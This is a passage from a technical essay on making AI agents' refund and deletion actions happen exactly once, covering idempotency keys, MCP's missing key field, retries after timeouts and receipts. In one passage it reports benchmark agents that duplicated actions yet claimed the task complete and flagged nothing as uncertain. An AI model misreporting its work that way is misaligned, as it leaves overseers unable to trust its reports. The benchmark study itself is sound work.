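In its v1 API, Stripe keeps idempotency keys for at least 24 hours and may then delete them. A worker that retries a refund two days later with the original key may therefore pay the customer again. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells clients not to retry after the first 24 hours, even with a new key. Instead, they should establish what happened by looking up the object, inspecting the request in Stripe's dashboard and using its event notifications. The executor's row therefore needs to include the time of the first attempt, so that the executor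 can stop retrying after 24 hours.

The executor should keep its own rows for longer than the provider keeps its keys, and each row has to last for as long as the policy engine would accept the approval. Otherwise, an agent could ask again under an old approval a month later and receive a new artefact when neither the executor nor the provider still has a record of the refund.

Several kinds of error need different treatment on v1:

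- If Stripe rejects a request before starting work on it, because a parameter is invalid or too many requests have arrived, it saves no result. The executor can use the key again once the problem is gone.
- A 409 conflict may mean that another request with the same key is still running. The executor should wait and retry with that key, since a new one could start a second refund.
- A 500 error, which signals a fault on Stripe's servers, leaves the outcome unknown. Stripe saves the error, so every retry with the same key returns it again, even if the refund went through.

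The last case shows a limit of v1's keys. They can prevent a second payment without revealing whether there was a first.

Automatically generated keys can also fail to prevent a repeated action. Stripe's libraries can create a key and reuse it when they retry, which works within a single call. But if worker A relies on such a key and crashes, worker B's library creates a different one. Stripe advises applications that retry across restarts to generate the key themselves and save it.

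Key storage can also fail. If the payment company Adyen cannot reach its store of keys, it returns a temporary error. According to its documentation, a client that keeps getting this error can either pause and try later or leave out the key and lose protection against duplicates. A refund executor should pause, because most customers would rather wait for a refund than receive it twice and be asked to return the extra money.

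### No common standard yet

Payment services share the idea but send the key in different ways. Jena and colleagues list Stripe, Adyen and several others that use a header called Idempotency-Key. PayPal uses a header called PayPal-Request-Id, while Square puts the key in the body of the request. An executor therefore needs separate code for each target service.

A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, would make the Idempotency-Key header a web standard. Version 08, dated 22 October 2026, is still a working document. The draft forbids clients to reuse a key with different contents and requires services to publish their rules, including when keys expire. It does not set a minimum lifetime for keys, and services don't have to compare the contents of requests.

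The draft is vague about how a service should answer a retry once the original request has completed. The service should send a response "consistent with the request being completed according to the user's intent". That could mean either replaying a saved response or trying failed work again, and Stripe has one interface that takes each approach. The working group is still discussing the wording.

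Jena and colleagues also point out that a client cannot assume a server supports the header without knowing beforehand. A server that ignores it may return an ordinary success response each time. Before relying on a new provider, a team can send the same refund request twice in the provider's test environment and count the refunds.

### The gap in MCP

MCP has no idempotency key. In May 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP". The client is responsible for enforcing it, and the NSA notes that implementers may get this wrong or overlook it.

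The NSA recommends adding expiry times and replay protection to messages. Replay protection rejects a message that has arrived before, so an attacker cannot trigger a second refund by resending a captured request. By itself, it does not help a legitimate client that lost the response, because the rejection of a retry does not include the result of the original request.

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol did not add a key. *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the part of the protocol that defines how messages travel over the web, requires headers for the protocol version, the method and the tool name, but none that identifies a repeated action. The request number cannot be used for this because, under the new rules, a broken response stream loses the request and the client has to issue it again under a new number.

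The server must also treat a closed stream as a cancellation and should stop work as soon as practical. If the connection drops during a refund, the server may stop before or after the payment, and the client can't tell which.

An earlier proposal, *Tasks* (Bansal and Chang, 2025), would have given some protection. It described a way to start a long-running call and fetch its result later. The client would choose the task's identifier, so after a timeout it could resend the request and the server could recognise the duplicate. Bansal and Chang warned that if the server chose the identifier, a client that lost the response could not retry safely. The version released that November (Model Context Protocol, 2025) nevertheless has the receiver generate the identifier, as does Model Context Protocol's later Tasks extension.

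In March 2026, MarlzRana's *wip* (2026) proposed a change to MCP's Python library that would let a client retry an ordinary tool call after a timeout with the same idempotency key. MCP tools can already be marked as idempotent, but clients have no standard place to put a key. A maintainer closed the proposed change the same day because the library cannot add fields that the specification lacks. The maintainer said the project had deferred idempotency keys to a future proposal and assigned them to its transport working group, but nobody had yet filed that proposal.

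Until MCP has a standard field, each tool has to define its own. UCP, a protocol for online shopping that can run over MCP, includes an "idempotency-key" in the arguments of a tool call. Munjal likewise advises developers to require a key for every tool that changes something. Ordinary software should fill in this field, because a model may generate a new key for each retry.

The missing field affects the refund in two places. An agent that loses its connection may resend its proposal under a new request number, and the policy engine can match it to the existing approval. If the payment provider is an MCP server, the executor depends on a refund tool that accepts a key argument and acts on it. Without that argument, no record kept by the executor can make it safe to retry without knowing whether the first attempt succeeded.

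## Acting when the outcome is unknown

Suppose the payment provider doesn't accept idempotency keys. At noon the executor sends the refund of 4000 cents on ch_81, and after 30 seconds it stops waiting for a reply. The refund's outcome is now unknown, because the executor can't tell whether the provider has paid the customer or still will.

### Three histories behind one timeout

The timeout fits three histories:

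- **Never executed.** The request got lost, or the provider dropped it.
- **Executed, reply lost.** The customer has the money, but the confirmation didn't arrive.
- **Still in progress.** The request is waiting somewhere, perhaps in a queue, and the provider will pay later. This is a late commit, an action that takes effect after the caller has stopped waiting for it.

The table shows how much the customer ends up with under each of four responses. It extends a similar table in *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), a test of how models decide whether to retry.

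| Response to the timeout | Never executed | Executed, reply lost | Still in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 dollars | 40 dollars | 40 dollars |
| Send again without a key | 40 dollars | 80 dollars | 80 dollars |
| Look for the refund, send again if it isn't there | 40 dollars | 40 dollars | 80 dollars |
| Send again with the original key | 40 dollars | 40 dollars | 40 dollars |

The third row assumes that the provider's list of refunds is up to date. If the list lags and only the reply was lost, checking it can also lead to a second payment, because the first refund went through but isn't listed yet.

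Liu and colleagues turn this into a rule for when a retry is justified:

```
retry if   the original key still protects this request
      or   in every history that fits the evidence, the first attempt
           has ended, had no effect and cannot take effect later
```

An empty list of refunds satisfies neither condition. A failure to open a connection usually satisfies the second, because the request never left the executor. He and Yu therefore require software to distinguish "no dispatch" from "no effect".

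### Why checking is not enough

One of two propositions in Li's *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) concerns a write that is not idempotent and accepts no idempotency key. Li proves that any recovery rule will produce a duplicate if the first request commits late enough, provided the rule depends only on what the caller can observe and always finishes the job within some time T when the first request never executed.

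To see why, suppose the executor checks for the refund and resends the request if nothing has appeared after an hour. It has to resend at some point, or a customer whose request was lost would never be paid. But if the first request is still in progress and takes effect after two hours, the executor gets the same result as if the request had been lost, however often it checks during the first hour. It therefore resends the request, and the provider pays that refund at once and the original an hour later. Waiting three hours before resending would still lead to a double payment if the first request took four.

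Li states the result for δ > T + λ, where δ is the delay before the late commit and λ is the time a new effect takes to show up in a lookup. The proof needs only δ + λ > T, since the first refund does not show up in a lookup until δ + λ has passed. Duplicates are therefore possible even when the commit is not very late, if new effects are slow to show up in lookups.

A known time limit solves the problem. If the provider guarantees that a request takes effect within two minutes of the timeout or not at all, and its list lags by at most one minute, a check three minutes after the timeout shows conclusively whether the request took effect. Li notes that few services document such a limit.

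The other proposition is that reusing a key is enough to make a request take effect exactly once. It assumes that the service executes each key at most once, returns the original outcome for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The executor resends the request with the same key until the service acknowledges it, so at least one copy takes effect. At most one does, because every copy carries that key, including any still in progress.

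This proof requires the first request to carry the key, because a key added to a retry can't protect a first request sent without one. The key must also still be valid when the retry is sent. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) checks payment software for keys that could expire before a retry, by comparing the longest delay a deployment allows between two attempts with the lifetime of the provider's keys.

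### What agents did in LIMBO

Li built LIMBO, a simulated company, to measure how often agents duplicate actions. Its six services are social media, billing, tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Tasks come from twelve templates, such as billing several customers for an invoice and then notifying the finance team. The simulator introduces one of twelve faults into a chosen call, and every model faces the same fault in the same circumstances. A ledger records each effect that takes place, so a double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

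The study covered 25,930 episodes with nine models. Most used a minimal agent program, but Li also tested three production ones (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI). Only two of the eleven ways to make a non-idempotent change accepted an idempotency key.

The table shows how often the agents produced a duplicate in the main experiment. In redelivery, the network delivers one request twice, and the agent sees an ordinary success.

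| Fault | What the agent sees | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| Server error after the action succeeded | Error 500 | 8% | 47% |
| Late commit, after 90 seconds | Timeout | 56% | 70–71% |
| Redelivery | Success | 74% | 75% |

(Li left the ninth model, GPT-4.1, out of the pooled figures because it completed only 87% of its episodes.)

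The frontier models did well with lost replies because they checked before retrying. Under late commits, this failed because they checked too early. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending still produced a duplicate, nearly always with a service whose lookups lag. For example, LIMBO's email service can take two minutes to list a sent message, so an email that goes out after 90 seconds may not be listed for three and a half minutes. An agent that waits two minutes after the timeout finds nothing and sends the email again.

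Better models helped somewhat with late commits. GPT-6 Astra duplicated the action in 25% of those episodes and Grok 4.7 in 72%, though the uncertainty is wide (13% to 42% for Astra). With redelivery, all six frontier models had nearly the same rate, since nothing prompts an agent to react. The production programs also made little difference, with overall duplicate rates of 27% to 30%, compared with 26% for the minimal program.

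Li then changed the services so that every non-idempotent write accepted a key. Across four models, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. It fell from 61% to 9% for late commits and from 74% to 7% for redeliveries. Agents attached a key in 98% of episodes without being told to. In 432 late-commit episodes, the agent retried the request with its original key, and none produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". An executor that takes the key from the artefact avoids both mistakes.

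Automatic retries had the opposite effect. Many client libraries resend a request after a timeout or server error without notifying the program that called them. When Li added up to three such retries, the share of episodes in which every required effect happened and none happened too often (exactly-once success) fell from 72% to 50%. The library turned every lost reply into a duplicate before the model received any sign of a fault.

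The agents' reports usually gave no sign of the duplicates. In the main experiment, 1,279 episodes contained a duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of them, and in 80% it also listed no operation as uncertain.

Unlike these agents, an executor can check every time because the check is in its code, but it still works from the client's side. Li tested the limits of such software by giving one version perfect knowledge of requests still in progress. That version reached 87% exactly-once success with the original services. Nearly all its remaining duplicates came from redelivery to services without keys, which no client can prevent.

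These percentages apply only once a fault has occurred, and don't measure how often real services have late commits or redeliver requests. The services are simulated, and twelve task templates are a small sample. Li set out the hypotheses for the main experiment in advance but added the tests of universal keys and of waiting afterwards, so the results of those tests are exploratory. Every task ended with an instruction to do each action exactly once. When Li removed that sentence for six models, late-commit duplicates rose from 58% to 71%, so agents with ordinary instructions may do worse.

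### What waiting can achieve

Li also tested software that delays an agent's retry of a write whose outcome is unknown. The software waits until a set time after the original request, plus any documented lag. It then looks for the write's effect and sends the retry only if it finds none.

In one test, every late request took effect after 90 seconds. In the other, the delays had a long tail, ranging from 40 seconds to two hours. The table gives exactly-once success and the average length of an episode in simulated minutes:

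| Method | Fixed 90-second delay | Long-tailed delays |
|---|---|---|
| No added software | 39%, 2.9 min | 34%, 2.8 min |
| Wait 60 seconds | 43%, 3.2 min | 42%, 2.9 min |
| Wait 120 seconds | 99%, 3.8 min | not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99%, 6.2 min | 67%, 6.1 min |
| Wait 15 minutes | not tested | 71%, 14.3 min |
| Wait 1 hour | not tested | 84%, 49.9 min |
| Keys on every write, attached by software | 93%, 1.5 min | 94%, 1.5 min |

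With the fixed delay, waiting 120 seconds was enough and worked slightly better than keys. With long-tailed delays, even an hour's wait was long enough in only 82% of cases. Most of the remaining cases ended in a duplicate, except where the agent never resent the request.

The exact percentages depend on the delays Li chose, and a real provider's delays may be much shorter. But an executor can't find a safe limit just by timing past requests, because its sample may not include the rare slow ones. It needs the provider to promise that requests older than the limit will never take effect.

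The keys fell short of 100% even though software attached them. Li recommends fixing one key for each intended action and using it in place of any key the model supplies on a retry, which suggests the tested version did not always do this.

### Why a service with no lookup did better

Counterintuitively, frontier models duplicated non-idempotent writes more often when the service had a lookup. Under faults where the action had taken effect or would do so, they duplicated 28% of these writes with an up-to-date lookup, 31% with a lagging one, and 13% with none.

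Agents asked the on-call operator for help in 87% of episodes when they had no way to check the outcome. If they could check, they usually did, and trusted a result that couldn't show whether a request was still in progress. The simulated operator could see what had happened and replied after 15 minutes, when a commit delayed by 90 seconds had already gone through. A real colleague may know no more than the provider's dashboard shows. The 13% figure also comes from a single social media platform, so it is weak evidence about services in general.

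One of Li's safety layers showed the same problem. The model was told that the layer would check before allowing an identical retry. With this layer, GPT-6 Sol's requests for the operator's help under late commits fell from 12% of episodes to 3%, and its late-commit duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The layer couldn't detect requests in progress either, but the promised check seems to have made the model less cautious.

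A lookup is still useful when a reply is lost, because finding the refund in the list confirms that it was made. An empty list should not be treated as equally conclusive evidence that no refund was made.

### How other studies compare

*Did It Happen?* (Sun, 2026) tested five models on pairs of cases with identical timeouts. In one case the action had taken effect, and in the other it hadn't. According to Li's summary, the models retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable key. The pairs don't include requests still in progress, so a status query looks like an adequate remedy in that study, but in LIMBO it fails when requests commit late.

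*IdempotencyBench* (Swamy, 2026) also keeps a hidden ledger of effects, but its reported results come from scripted agents rather than language models. Swamy argues that acting exactly once depends on the software that carries out the action, not the prompt, and finds that keys help only if they stay the same across retries. Results from scripted agents are little guide to what models choose to do, but they are more relevant to an executor, which is itself a script. LIMBO's results with real models support the finding about stable keys but partly contradict the claim about prompts, since the instruction to act exactly once did reduce duplicates.

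*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) separately tested how much a service's support for keys helps. The agents attached keys to every change, but only three of the twelve services recognised them. After a lost reply, two commercial models recovered in 33% of the tasks they could complete without a fault. When all twelve services recognised keys, recovery rose to 97% and no duplicates occurred.

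The evidence for software that checks before retrying is more mixed. Mansoor and colleagues found that a wrapper that does this greatly reduced duplicates. When Li reproduced the wrapper's check-before-retry step in LIMBO, average success across four models barely changed, and only the weakest model gained noticeably, from 59% to 62%. The results probably differ because the earlier test had a weak baseline, whereas Li's better models already checked on their own.

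Newer models still struggle with ambiguous replies. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), 15 agent configurations were tested on tasks that change something. Together they reached the goal in 39% of ordinary runs (70 of 180) and 22.5% of runs with an ambiguous reply (81 of 360). The largest drop for a single configuration was from 92% (11 of 12) to 46% (11 of 24).

All these studies introduced the faults deliberately. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, looked at failures that arose naturally when agents wrote and ran code. In each case, the code had made at least one change and then stopped with an error. They estimate that 24.6% of the agents' recoveries did lasting harm (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). Two thirds of the harmful recoveries in their sample duplicated an effect. The rest deleted data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product, which no idempotency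 key can prevent. The original failures were mostly ordinary programming errors in a shopping application, so they don't show how common late commits are.

### When the target service accepts no key

Before it sends the refund, the executor has to save a record of the attempt, as it would with a key, and switch off automatic retries in the provider's client library. AWS gives similar advice for its software for running workflows in recoverable steps. To limit a step to one attempt, a developer has to combine the "at most once" setting with a no-retry strategy, because the setting alone applies separately to each retry.

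If the provider lets callers add a note to a refund, the executor should put the artefact's identifier in that note. Otherwise a lookup might return a 40-dollar refund that a colleague issued by hand, and the executor might wrongly treat it as its own.

What the executor can do after a timeout depends on the service:

| What the service offers | What the executor does |
|---|---|
| A rule that rejects repeats | Sends the same request again |
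| A reliable lookup and a guaranteed time limit | Waits for the limit plus the lookup's lag, then sends again only if the effect is absent |
| A reliable lookup but no time limit | Records success if it finds the effect; otherwise records "unknown" and asks a person |
| No lookup | Records "unknown" and asks a person |

A rule that rejects repeats can serve the same purpose as an idempotency key. In the study by Sah and colleagues, a database's uniqueness rule blocked the second attempt at a change to its structure, so simple retries caused no duplicates there. A payment provider that refuses two refunds with the same reference number would offer similar protection. This also works for a late commit, because whichever request arrives second fails.

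For the other services, a lookup should report that the effect is present, that it is absent, or that the evidence is inconclusive, as the wrapper by Mansoor and colleagues does. It also has to check the whole effect, because if the executor requested 12 account deletions and only six accounts are gone, both "done" and "failed" would be incorrect.

"Unknown" can be a legitimate final answer. In *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested recovery software on 37 simulated cases. The software knew every way each service could behave, yet each of four strategies could confirm a safe completion in only 28 cases. More elaborate planning didn't raise that number because the services didn't provide the necessary evidence.

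The executor should return "unknown" to the agent rather than "failed", since an agent that receives "failed" is likely to propose the refund again. The artefact stays used, and a new proposal under the same approval should also return "unknown". He and Yu require reliable evidence that nothing happened, protection against late effects and a fresh authorisation before anyone tries again. The person who takes over therefore shouldn't just press "retry", but can ask the provider's support team to trace the request or cancel it permanently.

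Undoing the action is no safer while its outcome is unknown. If the executor tries to delete a record before the original request has created it, the deletion may do nothing and that request may then create the record. The undo request can also time out, leaving two unknown outcomes.

Repeating an action is sometimes better than stopping, because a missing action can do more harm than a duplicate. A second message to an on-call engineer is a nuisance, but if the only message got lost, an outage may continue all night. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), a study of faults in agents' actions, calls the choice between stopping and proceeding a policy decision that the software should make explicit. The policy engine can record that choice in the artefact so that the executor doesn't have to judge which mistake would be worse. For example, the artefact can allow the executor to repeat a message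 if the outcome is unknown, but never a refund.

None of this helps with redelivery, because the executor gets a normal confirmation and nothing triggers a check. It can look up the charge later and report a second refund, but by then the customer already has the money.

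## Limiting retries and recording what happened

After an attempt fails or gets no response, the executor can send the request again, check the state of the target service, ask a person, or stop. The choice depends on whether there is proof that the action did not happen, whether repeating it is safe because it is idempotent or still protected by its original key, and whether it is destructive (it deletes or overwrites something and may be impossible to undo).

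| Proof that nothing happened? | Idempotent or keyed? | Destructive? | Example | What the executor does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | No | The provider turned away a refund because it was too busy | Retries after a delay |
| Yes | Either | Yes | The connection failed before a deletion request left | Checks that the target hasn't changed, then retries once |
| No | Yes | No | A refund with a key timed out | Retries after a delay, with the same key |
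| No | Yes | Yes | A request to delete a database timed out | Reads back, and retries once only if the request can't affect a different or changed object; otherwise asks a person |
| No | No | No | A refund without a key timed out | Reads back, and stops if it finds the refund; otherwise asks a person |
| No | No | Yes | A request to delete the 100 oldest log files timed out | Sends nothing more, reads back and gives the result to a person |

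For non-destructive actions, the table follows Liu and colleagues' rule from the previous section. The limit of one retry for destructive actions is a judgement about risk, and no experiment has established that one is the right number.

Proof that nothing happened makes a retry safe but not necessarily useful. If the executor's login has expired or the amount is invalid, the next attempt will fail too. The agent program described in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) never retries authentication errors or bad requests. *ChromaFlow* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, also rules out retries for missing files and for commands that keep exiting with an error. Such retries take time and give the agent no new information.

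### Limits on attempts and time

An executor needs a maximum number of attempts and a deadline for the whole action. A time limit on each attempt is not enough, because ten attempts of 30 seconds each take five minutes. The deadline must also come before the provider deletes the idempotency key.

Between attempts, the executor should wait for a growing, randomised time. A common formula is:

```
delay before retry n = a random time between 0 and min(32 s, 0.5 s × 2^(n−1))
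```

The wait is at most half a second before the first retry, one second before the second, and 32 seconds from the seventh onwards. The program in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* uses a similar range. If the service requires a wait of more than about a minute, the program treats this as a usage limit and doesn't schedule an ordinary retry.

Random delays between retries matter when many programs fail at once. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in systems that serve language models, simulates 100 simultaneous failures with a provider that accepts 15 requests a minute. If every agent retries after exactly one second, they repeatedly hit the limit together. Random delays spread the retries out, but they don't raise the limit, so the last of the 100 still has to wait about six minutes.

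*RetryGuard* (2025), a study of overloaded cloud applications, found the same weakness in experiments. During a long overload, growing and randomised delays only spread the useless retries over more time. Retry budgets, which limit retries across all requests, usually to a fraction of normal traffic, worked better. If a shop sends 1,000 refunds during an hour-long outage and allows three retries for each, the provider may receive 3,000 extra requests. With a 10% budget, it receives at most 100. Even the smallest budget tested left some pointless retries, so RetryGuard switches retries off completely once it detects a lasting overload.

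The budget can also shrink when the service being called is overloaded. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) proposes a design in which a service signals overload when its queue is more than 80% full or its processors are more than 90% busy. Programs that call it then cut their budgets without waiting for their own requests to fail.

A circuit breaker stops all calls to a failing service, including first attempts. After five failures in a row, for example, the executor might stop calling the payment provider for a minute and then try one harmless request, such as looking up a charge. If that works, normal traffic resumes. The executor should check the breaker before redeeming an artefact, so that an outage doesn't use up approvals for refunds that were never sent.

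A retry budget can block the wrong requests if the executor applies it too early. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026) tested software in front of an overloaded language model. When the software counted each retry against the budget first, it refused 1,137 to 1,268 retries per run, more than half of them for calls that were still running. When it first looked for a running call that the retry could join, it refused none. For a refund, the executor should likewise check whether another worker is already handling it before counting a retry against the budget.

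### Three layers, 64 calls

Retry limits multiply when several layers of software each have their own. Suppose a job queue runs the executor, the executor calls the provider through a client library, and each layer makes up to four attempts. For every attempt by the executor, the library makes four calls. Each run of the job therefore makes 16, and the queue runs the job four times:

```
4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls
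64 × 30 s = 32 minutes, before adding any delays
```

Each programmer chose a reasonable limit of four and probably never saw the other two limits. Each call could pay the customer again unless a working idempotency key prevents it. Even then, the retries cause a long wait and add load to a provider that is already struggling.

The remedy is to let one layer decide whether to retry and to switch off retries in the others. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a single function that takes the error type, the attempts so far and the elapsed time, and returns one action. Its own program doesn't fully achieve this, because the inner retry count restarts each time the program pauses for a struggling service. Only a cap of five pauses and an overall deadline limit the total number of retries.

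The count has to survive restarts, so it belongs in the action's database row along with the key. It also has to carry over when the agent changes its plan, because otherwise the agent could get four more attempts just by rewording the plan. *ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a system for agents that control physical devices, keeps the remaining budget and any unresolved outcomes when the agent writes a new plan.

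### Why a second deletion can be dangerous

Because deletion is idempotent, it looks safe to repeat. But this assumes that nothing happens between the two requests. Suppose the agent has approval to delete a test database called "staging-db":

- At 12:00 the executor sends the request and gets no reply, because the request is stuck in a queue.
- At 12:01 it tries again, and the service deletes the database.
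- At 12:05 a colleague creates a new "staging-db" and loads a week's test data.
- At 12:10 the queue releases the original request, and the service deletes the new database.

Trofimov and Novikov (2026) explain in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* that deletion is idempotent but does not commute, meaning that the order of events matters. For example, the sequence delete, delete, create leaves a database, while delete, create, delete leaves none.

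The best remedy is a permanent identifier that the service never reuses. If the old database is db-7f21 and the new one is db-90ac, a late request to delete db-7f21 deletes nothing. The identifier also lets the executor check reliably whether the deletion worked. An executor that looks up "staging-db" after 12:05 finds the new database and may conclude that the deletion failed. Looking up db-7f21 instead shows that the old one is gone.

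A version precondition also protects against changes to the same object. The request becomes "delete db-7f21 if it is still at version 7", so the service refuses if someone has added data since the approval. The precondition is weaker if the request identifies the database only by name, because a new database with the same name may start at version 1 and eventually reach version 7.

*The Action Evidence Boundary for Consequential Agent Effects* (Schrock, 2026) extends this point beyond names. If an exchange rate, a default setting or the latest version of a code branch changes after approval, the action can have different consequences. The Internet-Draft requires the executor either to fix such values in the approved action or to check them again.

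If a service identifies resources only by name, the executor shouldn't automatically repeat a deletion that timed out, because the name may now belong to a new resource. A team can also forbid the reuse of deleted names, but someone will eventually forget the rule.

If the approved purpose was to have no staging database at all, deleting the new one would restore the intended state, but it would not be a retry. Li and colleagues illustrate this distinction with a robot that has to put an object in a cabinet. If the robot opened the door and it later swung shut, opening it again is a repair. If the robot doesn't know whether it has already placed the object, it has to look first, because placing it again could duplicate the work. Reopening a cabinet door is harmless, but the new database contains data that nobody has approved for deletion, so the executor needs a new artefact before deleting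 it.

### Hints from a tool's own server

The decision table requires the executor to know whether an action is destructive and whether it is idempotent. Since March 2025, MCP has let a server attach this information to each tool as annotations. The current Model Context Protocol schema defines four of them, apart from a display title:

| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't change its environment | False |
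| `destructiveHint` | It may make destructive changes as well as additions | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | It may interact with outside entities, as a web search does | True |

The defaults are cautious. A tool without annotations counts as one that may destroy something and isn't safe to repeat.

The annotations are only hints, and the schema warns clients never to base decisions about using a tool on hints from an untrusted server. A server can label a tool read-only and delete your files anyway, as a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog points out. The metadata can also be wrong by accident, because programmers change a tool's code and forget to update its description. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) advises clients to distrust such metadata by default.

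Even a true `idempotentHint` can mislead a client. The blog post gives "safe to retry on failure" as an example of what a client might conclude from it. A tool that deletes databases by name fits the definition of idempotent, but a delayed repeat of the call destroyed the new "staging-db". No annotation describes how to look up an outcome or undo an action.

Many servers provide no hints. In a random sample of 2,766 tools, *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found that 58.8% had none. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools and found that 26.0% had none, but a single publisher had supplied 45% of the tools, all with annotations. Excluding that publisher, the share with no hints was 47.2%.

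Most programs that receive the hints do not act on them. For *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) read the source code of 41 open-source applications and development kits that connect agents to MCP tools. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive had no effect. They then paired 269 destructive tools with the 25 applications in the group and found that 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval by default.

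If every application followed the cautious defaults and asked for approval unless a tool's annotations called it read-only or non-destructive, that share would fall to 5.4%. The remainder involves destructive tools that their own servers label as safe. But users would also have to approve 82.6% of the pairs involving harmless tools in the sample, up from 32.5%.

Because an executor performs a fixed set of actions, the team can test each one on the real service and record whether it is destructive, what makes a repeat safe and how to read back the result. A server's hint may then make the executor more cautious but never less. If a new version of a tool is marked as destructive when the previous one was not, the executor can stop using it until someone has reviewed the change.

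### Undoing an action

A deletion is easiest to undo before the data has been erased. With soft deletion, the service hides the object immediately and erases it later. Railway, for example, now waits 48 hours. The delay gives people time to notice a mistake, but the data still takes up space, and a shop that has to erase a customer's details can't just hide them indefinitely.

For other actions, the usual remedy is a compensating action, a new action that counteracts the old one, such as cancelling a hotel booking. It may not reverse every effect. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, putting the agent 100 euros over budget. The agent can cancel the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable.

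*The EMILIA Protocol* (Schrock, 2026) treats every refund, rollback or cancellation as a new action with its own authorisation, identifier and outcome. This seems right, because an automatic "undo" can do as much damage as the original action. The undo can also fail halfway, which Sah and colleagues list as one of five kinds of fault. As explained earlier, undoing an action whose outcome is unknown is unsafe. Trofimov and Novikov allow one exception, where the service itself checks whether the payment exists and refunds it only if it does.

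Transactional tools try to avoid the need for an undo. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, group an agent's calls into a transaction and treat each according to what it does:

- Atomix carries out reversible actions, such as a refundable booking, at once. If the transaction fails, it compensates for them in reverse order.
- It saves up changes that can wait, such as edits to local files, and applies them at the end.
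- It holds back irreversible actions, such as emails, until the whole transaction is ready.

Suppose an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. Atomix makes the three bookings and reports to the agent that the email is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings and discards the email. It also waits until no earlier work on the same bookings can still arrive.

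Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 on customer-service tasks for a shop, with a 30% chance of a fault in each call. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly (57%), and restoring a saved checkpoint and replaying the work completed 16. Six other methods completed 0% to 7%. The test therefore gives no reason to prefer Atomix to checkpoint and replay for recovery.

Irreversible actions separated the two. In 500 trials for each method, the workflow failed in a way that should have prevented an email or web notification from going out:

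| Method | Messages sent wrongly |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 of 500 |
| Checkpoint and replay | 200 of 500 |
| Compensation alone | 400 of 500 |
| No transaction | 500 of 500 |
| Atomix, with the message labelled as reversible | 300 of 500 |

Every method also delivered all 500 messages that should have gone out, so Atomix didn't reach zero by blocking everything. Two older techniques also reached zero, but needed 30 and 50 lines of code for the email tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. The last row matters most to anyone installing such a system, because it shows that the protection depends on a person labelling each action correctly. One wrong label let most of the messages through.

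Atomix is a prototype that runs in a single process. It also can't guarantee that two irreversible actions either both happen or neither does. If the first email goes out and the second keeps failing, Atomix can only record which one was sent. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that removing this limit would require cooperation from the outside services.

Some effects can't be undone, such as an email someone has read, a secret that has leaked, a machine that has moved, or data erased without a backup. Other people's reactions can't be undone either. A supplier who has started work on an order doesn't get those hours back when the shop cancels it. Even the 40-dollar refund is hard to reverse, because the shop would have to charge the customer's card again, probably without permission. The executor should therefore leave irreversible steps until last whenever the sequence of steps allows it.

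### Receipts

When it has finished, the executor writes a receipt, its own record of what it attempted and whether the action was confirmed, failed or remains unknown. Schrock's action-evidence draft, dated August 2026, sets a strict test for each outcome (it calls them EXECUTED, FAILED and INDETERMINATE):

| Outcome | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | An authoritative response that matches this exact action, identifier and account |
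| Failed | Authoritative evidence that the action had no effect |
| Unknown | The request may have reached the provider, and there isn't enough evidence for either of the others |

A timeout, a crash or a lost connection is never enough evidence to record an action as failed. A log that allows only "success" or "error" makes this mistake because it records timeouts as errors.

If the executor restarts and finds the record it saved before sending, but no outcome, Schrock's draft requires it to classify the action as unknown, even though the request may never have left. For a refund whose attempts all timed out, the receipt could look like this:

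```
{"receipt": "r-8841", "artefact": "a-5512", "key": "k-7f3a",
 "digest": "9c1e...", "identity": "shop-refunds",
 "attempts": 4, "outcome": "unknown",
 "evidence": "no reply to any attempt before the deadline"}
```

Reconciliation settles the question later. The executor, or a separate job, gets the provider's record through an authenticated channel and compares it with the action, the identifier, the account and the amount. If they match, it adds a second receipt and leaves the first one unchanged:

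```
{"receipt": "r-8842", "resolves": "r-8841", "outcome": "confirmed",
 "evidence": "provider's refund record carries key k-7f3a"}
```

If information is missing, outdated or conflicting, the outcome remains unknown. An assurance from the agent doesn't establish the outcome, and neither does an unauthenticated notification that appears to come from the provider. Reconciliation never sends the refund again. If it proves that the refund failed, Schrock's draft requires a new action for any further attempt.

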